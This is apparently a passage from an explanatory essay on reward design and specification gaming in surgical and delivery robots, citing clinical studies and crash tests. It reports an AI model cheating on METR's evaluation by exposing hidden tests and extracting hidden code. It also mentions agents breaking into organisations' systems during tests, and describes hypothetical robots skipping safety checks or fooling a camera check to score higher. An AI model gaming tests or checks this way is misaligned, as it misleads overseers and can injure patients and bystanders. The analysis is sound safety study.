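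Some researchers recommend shorter operations. *Continuous Relationship of Operative Duration with Risk of Adverse Perioperative Outcomes*, a study of 12,392 lung-cancer operations, found that the risk of complications rose steeply after 90 minutes. It suggests that keeping operations shorter than that may greatly reduce complications. A designer could read this as a reason to score a surgical robot on procedure time.

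Difficult cases take longer and also go wrong more often. Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 operations of one type. Eight hundred are easy, take 60 minutes and lead to complications in 1% of patients. The other 200 involve scarred or inflamed tissue, take 120 minutes and lead to complications in 6%. The long operations have six times the risk of the short ones, even though the extra time does no harm in this example.

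Now the hospital tells its surgeons to finish the difficult cases in 90 minutes, and the hurry raises the complication rate in those cases to 8%. The average operation falls from 72 minutes to 66, but the number of patients with complications rises from 20 to 24. A manager who knew only that longer operations had more complications would have expected that number to fall.

Researchers try to separate the two effects by adjusting for differences between patients, with mixed results. In *Mechanical biocompatibility of synthetic meshes in incisional hernia repair*, duration was linked to complications before adjustment for other factors, but afterward only chronic lung disease predicted them. *Risk of complications with prolonged operative time in morbidly obese patients* covers about 34,000 knee replacements. Before adjustment, blood clots in the deep veins followed 0.9% of operations longer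 than two hours and 0.3% of those shorter than one hour. After adjustment, the study found no significant link between duration and either infection or blood clots in the lungs.

*Increased operative time is an independent risk factor for surgical complications* found that longer knee-ligament operations in young patients were linked to more complications, even after adjustment for other factors. Each extra 15 minutes was associated with 19% higher odds of a complication, so an extra hour would double the odds if that pattern held. But researchers can adjust only for what the hospital recorded. If a surgeon spends half an hour working through unexpected scar tissue, the database may include the extra time but not the reason for it.

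The surgeon's skill is another possible explanation. In *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013) asked surgeons to rate videos of their peers performing weight-loss operations. The top-rated quarter took 98 minutes on average and had complications in 5.2% of patients, compared with 137 minutes and 14.5% for the bottom quarter. Telling the slower group to finish in 98 minutes would not make them as skilled as the faster group.

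Rottenstreich, Sela and colleagues (2018), in *Prolonged operative time of repeat cesarean is a risk marker*, dealt with this by counting a caesarean as long only if its time was longer than 90% of the same surgeon's recorded times. The term "risk marker" fits because staff can treat an unusually long operation as a reason to watch a patient closely, even if the length of the operation did not cause the problem.

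Longer operations probably do some harm in themselves. *Impact of operation duration on short-term and long-term prognosis*, on bowel surgery, lists plausible reasons: the wound is open to microbes for longer, the protective antibiotics wear off, and blood that pools in the legs can clot. So a robot that ties the same knots equally well in less time might help patients, but it would get the same score for speed as a robot that saved the same amount of time by skipping a check.

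### An invented gallbladder operation

The gallbladder stores bile and drains through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. To remove the gallbladder, a surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and the artery that supplies the organ. The common bile duct must stay intact, but in inflamed tissue it can look very similar to the cystic duct.

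Strasberg, Hertl and Soper (1995) proposed a check for this, the "critical view of safety". Before cutting either structure, the surgeon:

1. clears the fat and scar tissue from the area between the gallbladder, the liver and the bile duct;
2. separates the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver;
3. confirms that two structures, and only two, run into the gallbladder.

Suppose a designer gives an autonomous robot 100 points if the gallbladder is out at the end, minus one point for every minute taken. A careful operation lasts 60 minutes and scores 40. The robot can then improve its score in three ways, with minutes invented for the example:

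| Shortcut | Minutes saved | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping the critical view | 10 | The robot cuts the common bile duct by mistake |
| Pulling harder on the gallbladder | 4 | The tissue tears, or the two ducts line up and look like one |
| Cutting with heat close to the duct | 6 | The heat damages the wall of the duct |

A robot that takes all three shortcuts finishes in 40 minutes and scores 60. The shortcuts also make each other more dangerous. Pulling the ducts into line makes them harder to tell apart, and the robot has skipped the step that would have revealed that it had confused them.

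The patient may seem well when the timer stops and the robot receives its 60 points. Bile that leaks from a small hole can take days to cause pain and fever, and a duct damaged by heat can narrow over weeks or months until the patient develops jaundice.

The designer might add a penalty of 500 points for any bile-duct injury that the system detects during the operation. That sounds severe next to 100 points for success. But suppose that the careful method injures the duct once in 300 operations, the hurried method does so once in 100, and the system notices a third of the injuries in time. The extra risk is

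1/100 − 1/300 = 1/150

and the hurried method therefore loses an additional

500 × 1/3 × 1/150 ≈ 1.1 points

on average, while gaining 20. The penalty would have to exceed 9,000 points before the careful method scored better. That is equal to 9,000 minutes of operating time, or a little over six days.

Even a penalty of that size would not apply equally to every injury, because a cut duct may leak visible bile while a burnt one can look normal. A robot trained with this penalty could learn to cut fewer ducts but burn more of them, and its score would rise as detected injuries became rarer. Such delayed harm is an attribute missing from the score, like the passengers' falls on the bus.

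The hospital could instead wait 30 days and score the robot on how well the patient recovered. This would catch many more injuries, but injuries are so rare that the robot would learn from them very slowly. If 1 in 300 operations causes an injury, there is about a 5% chance that 900 operations would include none.

Another option is to withhold all 100 points unless the robot achieves the critical view. A person or program then has to judge whether the view is good enough. Nijssen, Schreinemakers and colleagues (2015) found a similar problem with human surgeons when they reviewed videos of gallbladder operations in the Netherlands. The surgeons' notes often recorded a critical view that the video did not confirm. A robot under time pressure could learn to produce an image that passes the check with as little dissection as possible, much as the robot arms in the *SOLE-R1* experiments learned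 to position objects so that a camera model would report success.

### How often surgeons injure the bile duct

The invented rates can be compared with clinical ones. Flum, Dellinger and colleagues (2003) found common bile duct injuries in 0.5% of about 1.57 million gallbladder removals in Medicare, the American insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Other studies report lower or higher rates, partly because some count minor leaks and others count only injuries that need major repair.

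The same study looked at a different identification check, in which the surgeon injects dye and X-rays the ducts. The injury rate was 0.39% with the X-ray and 0.58% without it. A later analysis of Medicare patients in Texas (Sheffield et al., 2013) found a similar raw difference, but it was no longer statistically significant after an adjustment designed to remove hidden differences between patients and surgeons. Careful surgeons may both use the X-ray more and injure fewer ducts, so research on these checks has the same problem as research on procedure time.

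Yegiyants and Collins (2008) reported one bile-duct injury in 3,042 operations at a hospital where surgeons used the critical view, compared with about 15 expected at a rate of 0.5%. That is encouraging, but this study also had no randomised comparison group. A trial would need many thousands of patients to measure such a rare injury.

When human surgeons cut the wrong duct, they usually believe it is the right one. Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003) analysed 252 bile-duct injuries from keyhole operations and attributed 97% of them to misperception. If an autonomous robot makes the same cut, investigators should therefore consider misperception first. As with the robot that crosses on red, they could test this in a simulator, by giving the robot correct labels for both ducts and checking whether it still cuts the wrong one.

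### STAR, a robot that joins bowel

In the two best-known experiments in autonomous soft-tissue surgery, both by teams at Johns Hopkins University, the robot was slower than surgeons. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) tested the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*. STAR stitches two cut ends of bowel together, a procedure called anastomosis, and the join can leak if it is done poorly.

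STAR maps the tissue with its cameras and proposes plans for where to stitch. The operator chooses one, and the robot places the stitches one by one, moving in when the tissue pauses between breaths. It checks the tissue again after each stitch, and if the tissue has shifted more than 3 millimetres from the plan, it alerts the operator to start a new plan.

Saeidi and colleagues compared STAR with surgeons on synthetic bowel. STAR completed five joins, and surgeons completed four by hand with keyhole instruments and four with a da Vinci robot. A "correction" below means somebody had to reposition the needle. The researchers used corrections as a measure of avoidable tissue damage.

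| Method | Average time | Corrections per stitch | Variation in stitch spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 55.4 minutes | 0.17 | 26% |
| Surgeon, by hand | 51.1 minutes | 1.03 | 45% |
| Surgeon, with da Vinci | 32.0 minutes | 0.44 | 41% |

On time alone, STAR comes last. It needed the fewest corrections and spaced its stitches most evenly, and even spacing helps to prevent leaks.

STAR spent most of its extra time on precautions. Replanning and human supervision took 19.7 minutes per join, more than a third of the total. The team also limited the robot's speed, partly to reduce the risk that small planning errors in tight corners would damage tissue. These precautions would be the obvious places to save time if someone retuned STAR to finish sooner. For example, raising the replanning threshold from 3 millimetres to 6 would mean fewer interruptions. But the planned gap between stitches is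 only 3 millimetres, so a stitch could then be off by the full distance to the next one without triggering a new plan.

Saeidi and colleagues also used STAR on four live pigs and compared them with one pig that a surgeon operated on by hand. They kept the animals for a week, then removed the join and measured the pressure at which it leaked. They stopped each test at 1.2 pounds per square inch (psi) to preserve the tissue.

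| Animal | Time | Stitches | Pressure reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, pig 1 | 59.7 minutes | 24 | 0.23 psi |
| STAR, pig 2 | 55.6 minutes | 17 | 0.12 psi |
| STAR, pig 3 | 65.7 minutes | 24 | 1.2 psi |
| STAR, pig 4 | 67.0 minutes | 21 | 1.2 psi |
| Surgeon, pig 5 | 25.6 minutes | 21 | 1.2 psi |

A score based on minutes would rank pig 2 as STAR's best operation, although its join withstood the least pressure. The joins from the two slower robotic operations reached the limit of the test. Four animals are far too few to show that speed weakened the joins, and the surgeon's join also reached the limit after an operation that took less than half as long. The table does show that a time score can rank operations in the wrong order, and that the measurement revealing the mistake may come a week later.

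The results also call for some caution about Saeidi and colleagues' conclusion that STAR could match expert surgeons on leaks. The average pressure of 0.69 psi agreed with their earlier work, but it combines two joins that reached the limit with two that failed at a fifth of that limit or less. The robot also had more help than in the synthetic tests. A person fine-tuned its starting position and approved each firing of the needle, and 29 of its 86 stitches needed manual adjustment.

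### SRT-H, a robot that learned from demonstrations

The second system, described in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), worked on gallbladders using two learned policies. The upper policy uses the view of the scene to generate an instruction in ordinary words, either for the next step or to correct a mistake. The lower policy turns that instruction into movements. In the test, the system completed its task on all eight previously unseen pig gallbladders without human intervention.

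The robot performed one phase of the operation, clipping and cutting the duct and the artery. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset for training such systems, divides this phase into 17 steps. ZME Science reports that SRT-H corrected itself about six times per procedure and was slower than human surgeons. According to Danford (2025), the university described SRT-H's precision as expert-level.

Eight successes out of eight is an impressive result for a sequence this long, but eight trials are too few to show that failure is rare. A robot that failed one time in ten would still have a 43% chance of completing eight in a row. The organs were also outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. In a normal operation, the surgeon exposes and identifies the two structures before the clipping begins. The test therefore provides little evidence about the most dangerous shortcut in the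 invented example, which is to skip that identification.

Neither experiment tested what happens when a learning robot is rewarded for speed. STAR follows plans that its software calculates and a person approves. SRT-H learned by imitating recorded movements, so it had no reward to exploit. Shahid and colleagues stress that it is not a reinforcement learning system.

A robot trained by imitation can also copy bad habits. If the surgeons who record the demonstrations rush when placing the final clip, the robot may rush too. Engineers could introduce a time target later by training several versions on the same demonstrations and releasing the fastest one that completed all 17 steps. If that version pulled harder on the tissue, they would notice only by checking the tissue's condition.

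### What surgical reward functions count

Systems that do use reinforcement learning vary in what they penalise. Designers can penalise some kinds of tissue damage, as in the suturing reward described earlier, but no standard formula requires this.

Like GPT-4o's first formula for the robot arm, a surgical reward can favour speed without an explicit term for it. SurRoL, an open simulator with ten surgical training tasks, gives the robot −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, and 0 once it has. Robotics researchers often use this pattern because it is simple. The reward does not depend on how hard the robot pulls.

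Shahid and colleagues write that rewarding a robot only for success reduces reward hacking. This does remove one source of it, because the robot can't repeatedly collect points for partial progress. But a reward in the SurRoL form still favours any unsafe shortcut that reaches the goal sooner.

The review makes the stronger claim that rewards that add up success, speed and safety with fixed weights frequently produce policies that give up important safety constraints to finish faster. This is the behaviour in the gallbladder example. The claim would be important evidence if the review gave a count or described experiments in which this happened, but it only cites three works.

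In their review, Shahid and colleagues illustrate reward hacking in surgery with a robot that minimises the length of its path by vibrating the tool. The example is hard to interpret because vibration makes a tool travel further. It would help only if the system missed small movements when measuring the path, for example by recording the position too rarely. That is conceivable, but they do not say whether anyone has observed it.

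The review also gives 220 as both the number of studies it included and its total number of references, although some of those references are guidance documents. Its estimate that fewer than 3% of applied studies use formal safety methods is based on the researchers' impression of the field. The arithmetic of weighted rewards still supports the review's warning about them, but these problems leave it unclear how often the warning comes true.

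The paper reports that most surgical reinforcement learning takes place only in simulation, and that current platforms do not routinely model bleeding, smoke or changes in blood supply. Many also treat tissue as uniform and elastic. A robot trained on simulated tissue that never bleeds cannot learn to avoid causing bleeding. It may also learn to pull hard, because this exposes the target faster and the simulated tissue always springs back.

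Better measures of movement would not necessarily solve this. Shahid and colleagues cite a systematic review by Younes and colleagues, which found that performance measures in robotic surgery rarely correlated with results for patients. Completion time, path length and smoothness describe only what the instruments did, so a designer who cares about harm to the patient, such as blood loss and leaking joins, has to measure it separately.

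### Speed and error in surgical training

Surgeons in training also work against the clock, and their examiners have long combined time with penalties for mistakes. Derossis, Fried and colleagues (1998), at McGill University in Montreal, designed a set of exercises in a box with keyhole instruments, which later became the basis of an American certification exam. Each exercise uses the same kind of formula:

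score = time limit − time taken − penalty for errors

In one exercise, the trainee moves six small objects between pegs within 300 seconds. The penalty is the percentage of objects that the trainee drops out of view and cannot transfer, so losing one of the six lowers the score by about 17 points. Each second saved adds one point, so a trainee who saves 20 seconds by working carelessly and loses one object still gains about 3 points overall.

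The formula has the same weakness as the robot's score, but this is tolerable in training because a lost plastic object hurts nobody and a good result in the exercise does not entitle a trainee to operate alone. Unlike the hypothetical gallbladder robot's work, a trainee's work in other exercises is also inspected after the clock stops. The examiner may measure how far a cut strayed from its line or test whether a knot holds.

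Simulator experiments can also test how hurrying affects surgeons, which the hospital studies of operating time cannot. In *The Effect of Stress-Inducing Conditions on the Performance of a Laparoscopic Task*, Moorthy, Munz and colleagues (2003) had surgeons move objects with keyhole instruments under several kinds of stress, including an instruction to work as fast as possible. Under stress, the surgeons made more errors and their movements became less economical. The study was small, and moving objects in a box is much simpler than surgery. But the same surgeons did the same task under each condition, so differences in skill or case difficulty cannot explain the result.

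This evidence does not apply directly to robots. Hurried people make mistakes because their attention and coordination suffer, but a machine may place a stitch just as accurately at twice the speed. The danger of scoring a robot on speed is that it may learn to skip steps or make rougher contact, even if its coordination is perfect.

### Adverse-event reports

Almost all reported accidents with surgical robots involve machines under a surgeon's control. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports sent to the FDA from 2000 to 2013. They included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, but about three-quarters of the reports concerned device malfunctions with no reported injury. Typical problems were burnt or broken pieces falling into the patient, electrical sparks from instruments, and unintended instrument movements.

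Reports of instruments moving by themselves in surgeon-driven robots are not evidence of specification gaming, because these robots have no score to improve. The likelier causes are a mechanical fault, a software error or an accidental touch of the controls.

The reports can't be used to calculate accident rates either. Manufacturers must report certain events, but hospitals and surgeons leave many others unreported, and the FDA does not establish the cause of each reported event. A death during a robotic operation can enter the database even if the patient would have died in the same operation done without a robot.

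If autonomous robots reach hospitals, a database of malfunctions could easily miss an unsafe shortcut. Suppose the gallbladder robot skips the critical view, damages the bile duct with heat and finishes in 40 minutes, while its motors, cameras and software all work normally. When the patient returns with jaundice six weeks later, the hospital may record a known complication of gallbladder surgery and file no device report.

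## How physical harm differs from the harm done by text systems

Text systems, which only produce text or code, also game their specifications, but many researchers think this fault is more serious in a robot. In *Embodied AI*, a policy paper on AI systems with physical bodies, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue that such systems can cause immediate physical damage more easily than virtual ones, and list misspecified goals among the possible causes. They also concede that many of the risks extend those of virtual systems.

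### What cheating damaged in a text system

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, encountered specification gaming when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating:

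| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of the three measurements as robust. The direct damage was to the measurement, and METR could limit it by scoring the same attempts in several ways. It also had other evidence about the model's abilities, including benchmark results from OpenAI.

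The cheating could still have hurt someone indirectly. A hospital that believed the highest figure might trust the model to write dosing software that it couldn't write safely. But a patient would be harmed only if the hospital believed the figure, installed the software and failed to test it. A delivery robot that cuts in front of a pedestrian to save a second can injure them without anyone making a further mistake.

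### Speed, energy and stopping distance

Take an illustrative delivery robot that weighs 40 kilograms. Its energy of motion is

E = ½ × mass × speed²

and its stopping distance is

distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

Suppose it needs 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Doubling its speed from 4 to 8 kilometres per hour has these effects:

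| | 4 km/h | 8 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Time to travel 1 km | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Energy of motion | 25 joules | 99 joules |
| Distance covered before braking | 0.33 metres | 0.67 metres |
| Distance covered while braking | 0.31 metres | 1.23 metres |
| Total stopping distance | 0.64 metres | 1.90 metres |

Halving the travel time quadruples the energy and roughly triples the stopping distance. A score based only on time would include the 7.5 minutes saved but none of the other quantities in the table.

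The two effects combine in a collision. If a pedestrian steps out 1.5 metres ahead, the slower robot stops with almost 0.9 metres to spare. The faster one has 0.83 metres left when it starts to brake. It hits the pedestrian at about 4.6 kilometres per hour, which is faster than the slower robot was going before it braked.

Energy is only a rough guide to injury, though. A robot that knocks someone over usually keeps rolling, so it transfers only part of its energy to the person.

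### Crash tests with dummies

Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) tested injury risk directly in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*. They drove a mobile robot along a rail into two crash-test dummies at a Swiss car-testing centre. One represented a child of three to five and weighed 15 kilograms, and the other represented an average American man and weighed 81.5 kilograms.

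The robot weighed 60 kilograms, similar to some delivery and cleaning robots, or 133 kilograms with another adult dummy as a passenger. It struck the child dummy 14 times, on the head, chest or lower legs, and the adult dummy five times, on the lower legs. Its contact surface was a flat piece of nylon.

The researchers assessed head injury risk with a standard measure called the head injury criterion. It combines how sharply the head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts, over a period of up to 15 milliseconds, and gives extra weight to high acceleration. The car industry's limit for this dummy is a score of 500, which corresponds to a 5% chance of serious injury.

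| Speed at impact | Child's head: injury score | Child's chest: chance of serious injury | Adult's shin: chance of fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s (3.6 km/h) | 10 | Not significant | 7.7% |
| 1.5 m/s (5.4 km/h) | 44 | Not significant | 14.9% |
| 3.1 m/s (11.1 km/h) | 549 | 32.4% at 60 kg, 50.8% at 133 kg | 33.2% |

The head and shin results are for the 133-kilogram version. A head score of 549 means about a 14% chance of serious injury. In the fastest tests, the child also had a 20% chance of a serious neck injury.

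Between the two higher speeds, the robot's energy rises about fourfold, but the head injury score rises more than twelvefold. A designer who relies on the energy calculation alone would therefore underestimate how much more dangerous a robot can be to a child's head when it goes twice as fast.

The calculation also exaggerates the importance of the robot's weight. Paez-Granados and Billard simulated head impacts with a model in which the force depends on the "effective mass" of the two colliding objects:

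effective mass = 1 / (1/robot mass + 1/head mass)

The child dummy's head weighs 2.7 kilograms. The effective mass in a collision is 2.4 kilograms with a 20-kilogram robot and 2.6 kilograms with a 133-kilogram robot. Above about 20 kilograms, extra robot weight therefore makes little difference to the head, although it did make the chest injuries worse. The risk falls substantially only when the robot weighs less than 10 kilograms.

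All these results depend on relative speed. If a child walks toward the illustrative robot at 1.1 metres per second, they collide at 2.2 metres per second when the robot is travelling at 4 kilometres per hour, and at 3.3 metres per second, faster than any of the tests, when it is travelling at 8. In the simulation, children aged 3 to 12 had a 5% risk of a skull fracture at 1.41 metres per second, so even the slower robot could be dangerous if it failed to brake.

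Some delivery robots can go much faster. Serve Robotics gives a top speed of 11 miles per hour (4.9 metres per second) for its newest model, and a pedestrian walking towards the robot would add to the speed of impact. A score based on time rewards a robot for using its top speed near people, though it may never do so.

These tests have large gaps. Most combinations of speed and body part were tested only once, and the injury probabilities for children are scaled from adult data because records of injured children are scarce. The adult dummy represented a man of average build. Paez-Granados and Billard cite evidence that women over 70 are 1.89 times as likely to suffer a fracture, so the shin figures probably understate the danger to them. The tests may overstate the danger from robots that brake or have softer surfaces, because the test robot did not brake and its front was hard. In the simulation,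 a rubber surface cut the head injury score by up to 93%.

When a robot hits a pedestrian, the fall can cause worse injuries than the collision itself. In 7 of the 14 tests with a child dummy, and 1 of the 3 in which the adult dummy fell, hitting the concrete floor would probably have caused a serious head injury. This happened at both low and high speeds, because the height of a fall doesn't depend on the robot's speed. But a dummy can't put out a hand or step back to regain its balance, so the tests don't show how often a real pedestrian would fall.

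### Injuries that cannot be undone

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, treats recovering from failures as a separate requirement from avoiding them, because physical actions are typically irreversible. A surgeon can't undo a cut to a bile duct the way a software company can restore a deleted database from a backup.

Software actions can be irreversible too. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, examined 998,481 actions that the company's models had taken through tools, such as running code or sending messages. About 8,000 of these actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible.

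The percentage may be inaccurate because Anthropic's own model, Claude, made the ratings, and the company could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action, an email to a customer, may do no harm. Harm from a text system can also outlast a physical injury, since a leaked medical record can stay public forever and a broken shin usually heals.

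Most of a robot's movements are also harmless. A robot could pass a thousand pedestrians at a distance of 10 centimetres without touching any of them, but the next may be a child who steps sideways and is hit, and correcting the robot's software afterwards would not undo the injury.

### Time for somebody to step in

People can often check a software agent's work before it takes effect. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action. In a larger sample of tool actions, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Experienced users let Claude Code run without approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupt it more often.

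Having a supervisor judge each movement would not work for a delivery robot. At 8 kilometres per hour, the robot would travel almost 7 metres if the supervisor took three seconds to decide. Feng and colleagues describe the general problem as physical dynamics amplifying a failure before anyone can correct it.

A program can usually wait for approval without making matters worse, but a robot can cause harm just by stopping. If it stops halfway across a road, it may be in the path of a bus, and if it stops suddenly on a pavement, it could trip the person walking behind. The difference is not one of speed, since a program can delete a thousand files faster than any robot can hit someone.

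A surgical robot has more opportunity to wait. STAR, the bowel-stitching robot, could pause for a person's approval before firing the needle because the tissue would usually still be in place a few seconds later.

Approving a robot's plan in advance only partly substitutes for watching its movements. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) distinguishes a bad plan from one that looks right but is carried out badly. "Go round the pedestrian and continue to the crossing" is a sensible plan whether the robot leaves a metre of clearance or 10 centimetres. A supervisor who reads only the plan would miss the shortcut of passing so close.

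The same movement may also be safe in one place and dangerous in another. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the engineer George Pappas gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand. A reviewer therefore needs to know what is around the robot at that moment, as well as its planned action.

### People who did not agree to the risk

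People choose to use a chatbot and can ignore its answers, but pedestrians don't choose to meet a delivery robot and can avoid it only by leaving the pavement. The crash tests suggest that small children, who are too young to consent to the risk, face some of the greatest danger.

When a delivery robot goes faster, the customer gets the meal sooner and the company completes more deliveries, while pedestrians take on extra risk and get nothing in return. That risk is also easy to leave out of the robot's score. If customers dislike cold food, the company will see it in their ratings and orders, but neither measure includes a pedestrian who had to jump aside.

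Surgical patients agree to an operation, usually after discussing its risks. Their consent covers less than it seems to if nobody has told them that the robot earns points for finishing early. A patient might reasonably accept the normal risk of a bile-duct injury but refuse the added risk of skipping the critical view of safety.

Text systems can also affect people who never chose to use them. In Anthropic's sample of agent actions, one of the riskier groups was retrieving patients' medical records for the agent's user. If an agent showed a record to the wrong person, it would harm a patient who may not have known about the agent.

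### Learning from injuries

A robot that learns around people can hurt someone each time it fails, whereas a text system can fail a programming exercise a million times during training and mainly waste computing time.

When accidents are rare, it takes many trials to detect that hurrying makes them more common. Suppose that careful crossings end in a collision once in 10,000 times, and hurried ones twice in 10,000. To detect the difference with reasonable confidence (two standard deviations), a company would need about 120,000 crossings of each type, with about 12 collisions in the careful crossings and about 24 in the hurried ones.

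A fleet with Starship's 125,000 crossings a day could collect that much evidence in two days, but it would have had 36 collisions by then. A company would rather use a simulator to learn that hurrying is dangerous, provided that the simulated risks are realistic.

Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, think that robots cannot avoid this problem altogether. A robot is unlikely to get a skill that involves force, such as massaging a neck, right the first time, and each attempt on a person carries some risk. They argue that a robot needs to be able to go beyond its safety thresholds and learn from the result.

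As part of their case, they asked each of three AI models that interpret images to plan the forces for helpful tasks, such as setting a dislocated wrist, and harmful ones, such as breaking a wrist. Adding an instruction never to injure a human cut the share of harmful requests that produced a forceful plan from 53% to 19%, but it also cut the share for helpful requests from 50% to 38%.

No robot carried out the plans, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have helped or hurt anyone, but it does suggest that a blanket ban on risk would rule out some useful care. Even if some risk is allowed, robots need not practice on people. SRT-H, for instance, worked on pig gallbladders outside the body, and crash-test dummies can measure how hard a robot hits. Such practice reduces the mistakes a robot makes on people, but some will remain because a dummy or a detached organ does not behave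 like a patient.

### Harm that the sensors miss

A text system's output is easy to record completely because it is text. METR, for example, could find GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits in the model's submissions. A robot's log contains its commands and sensor readings, but these may not show the contact that injured somebody.

In the chest tests, at 3.1 metres per second, the 60-kilogram robot hit the child dummy with a peak force of 1.26 kilonewtons, and the 133-kilogram version hit it with 1.27. A robot that recorded only peak force would record almost identical values for the two collisions. But the sensor inside the dummy showed that the heavier version compressed the chest by 27.6 millimetres instead of 23.4, which raised the estimated chance of serious injury from about a third to a half.

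A penalty for peak force would still miss much of the difference in harm. No sensor measures the effect of a collision on a pedestrian's ribs, and the researchers note that a blow to the chest can damage internal organs without breaking a rib.

A complete record of a text system's output may also leave out the consequences. If a chatbot tells somebody with appendicitis to stay at home, the log will contain all of the advice but won't show that the appendix later burst. The chatbot's designers mainly lack a record of what happened to the person, while the robot's designers also lack a full record of what the machine did.

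### Objections to treating robots as a special case

The sharp distinction between text systems and systems that can cause physical harm has become harder to defend. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that software agents working through tools had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests. The agents moved no machinery, but a similar intrusion into a hospital, factory or power grid could in principle injure people. Test environments meant to contain a text system's mistakes can also fail to do so.

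Software also spreads faster than robots. A company can give millions of people a faulty chatbot in a day, but it has to build and deliver each additional robot. If a chatbot answered 10 million health questions a day and one answer in a million led to a serious injury, there would be 10 serious injuries a day. A robot fleet making 125,000 crossings a day would have to seriously injure someone once in every 12,500 crossings to do as much harm.

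Robots share some of this disadvantage because they also run on software. Feng and colleagues include wireless updates and shared AI models among the links that connect a fleet. If Starship changed how much weight its software gives to a red light, the change could reach thousands of robots at once. The number of robots would still limit how many people they could hit, but a fleet of thousands could hit more people than one robot in a laboratory.

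Another objection is that a robot at walking pace may give someone a bruise, while bad medical advice can kill. The crash tests partly support this, since a blow to the child's head or chest at 1.0 metre per second showed no significant risk of serious injury. But a frail person who falls may hit the ground just as hard after a slow collision as after a fast one. Paez-Granados and Billard's simulation also predicts that a robot moving at only 0.15 metres per second could give a child under 18 kilograms a concussion if it hit the child's head.

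Defenders of the distinction can reply that advice does harm only if somebody follows it. Perlo and colleagues likewise write that virtual systems can cause harm, but not directly in the physical world. The need for someone to act on the advice is a safeguard when the reader is a doctor who can spot the error, but it offers much less protection to a frightened patient with nobody else to ask.

The same AI model can also be used in either a text system or a robot. Feng and colleagues observe that a perception model may be harmless by itself and dangerous once it controls motors. Language models now both generate text and control robots. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), researchers gave 72 language models harmful instructions for a simulated medical robot, and on average the models complied with 54.4% of them.

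Obeying a harmful instruction is different from gaming a score, so that percentage doesn't measure how often these models would take shortcuts. The study is more useful as a warning that safety training may carry over poorly to robots, because a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may refuse less often when it has to reply in the rigid format of robot commands. This explanation draws on earlier research, and the 54.4% figure is not a test of it. Still, a hospital would be unwise to assume that a model that behaves safely as a chatbot will also do so when it controls a robot.

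### Differences of kind, degree and deployment

Physical harm from robots differs in kind from the harm done by text, because a robot can injure someone by its own movement, without anyone reading its output, believing it or connecting it to a machine. A moving robot also has momentum, so it needs some distance to stop even after its software has recognised the danger. Text can also lead to serious harm, but not through direct contact or momentum.

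Compared with text systems, robots generally do harm that is harder to reverse, do more harm while learning, and leave more of it unrecorded by their sensors, but these are differences of degree. A sent email or a stolen record can't be taken back either, and text systems also have consequences that go unrecorded. Robots can make many of their mistakes in simulators or on dummies, without hurting people, and better practice and better sensors would narrow the gap.

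Consent and time for review depend on the deployment. A delivery robot in a fenced warehouse encounters only trained workers who know it is there, but on a pavement it can also encounter toddlers. Designers can allow a surgical robot to wait between stitches. The amount of harm also depends on the deployment. A coding agent that cheats on the safety tests for a radiotherapy machine could hurt more people than a delivery robot hurrying along an empty street at 4 kilometres per hour.

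## Tests of safeguards: penalties, constraints and hard limits

Engineers have three main ways to stop a robot scored on speed or efficiency from hurting people. A penalty subtracts points for each harm, so the robot can still score higher by causing harm if that saves enough time. A safety constraint sets a maximum for expected harm, and engineers train the robot to find the highest-scoring policy that stays within it. A hard limit, such as a speed cap or an automatic stop, works outside the learned policy and overrides it.

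Better perception is also a safeguard, and *SafeDojo* (2026) lists it alongside training methods and interventions while the robot runs. But better perception does not change what the robot is rewarded for.

### A penalty tested on a real robot

Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025), in *SLAC*, tested a penalty on a physical robot with two arms and a wheeled base. The robot first learned a repertoire of movements in a crude simulator, where it earned points for variety rather than for completing any task. At each step it lost 0.2 points for a collision and 0.05 for excessive force, and it also lost points for large or abrupt commands. The physical robot then learned each of four tasks by choosing from that repertoire, with 50 minutes of practice per task.

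The table compares a robot trained with SLAC with one that learned entirely in the real world and one that started from simulated experience of the task. It counts successes in ten attempts after training and safety violations during real-world practice.

| Task | SLAC | Learned from scratch | Simulation, then real practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a whiteboard | 9 successes, 1 violation | 0 successes, 8 violations | 4 successes, 34 violations |
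| Wiping it around an obstacle | 8 successes, 4 violations | 0 successes, 22 violations | 2 successes, 37 violations |
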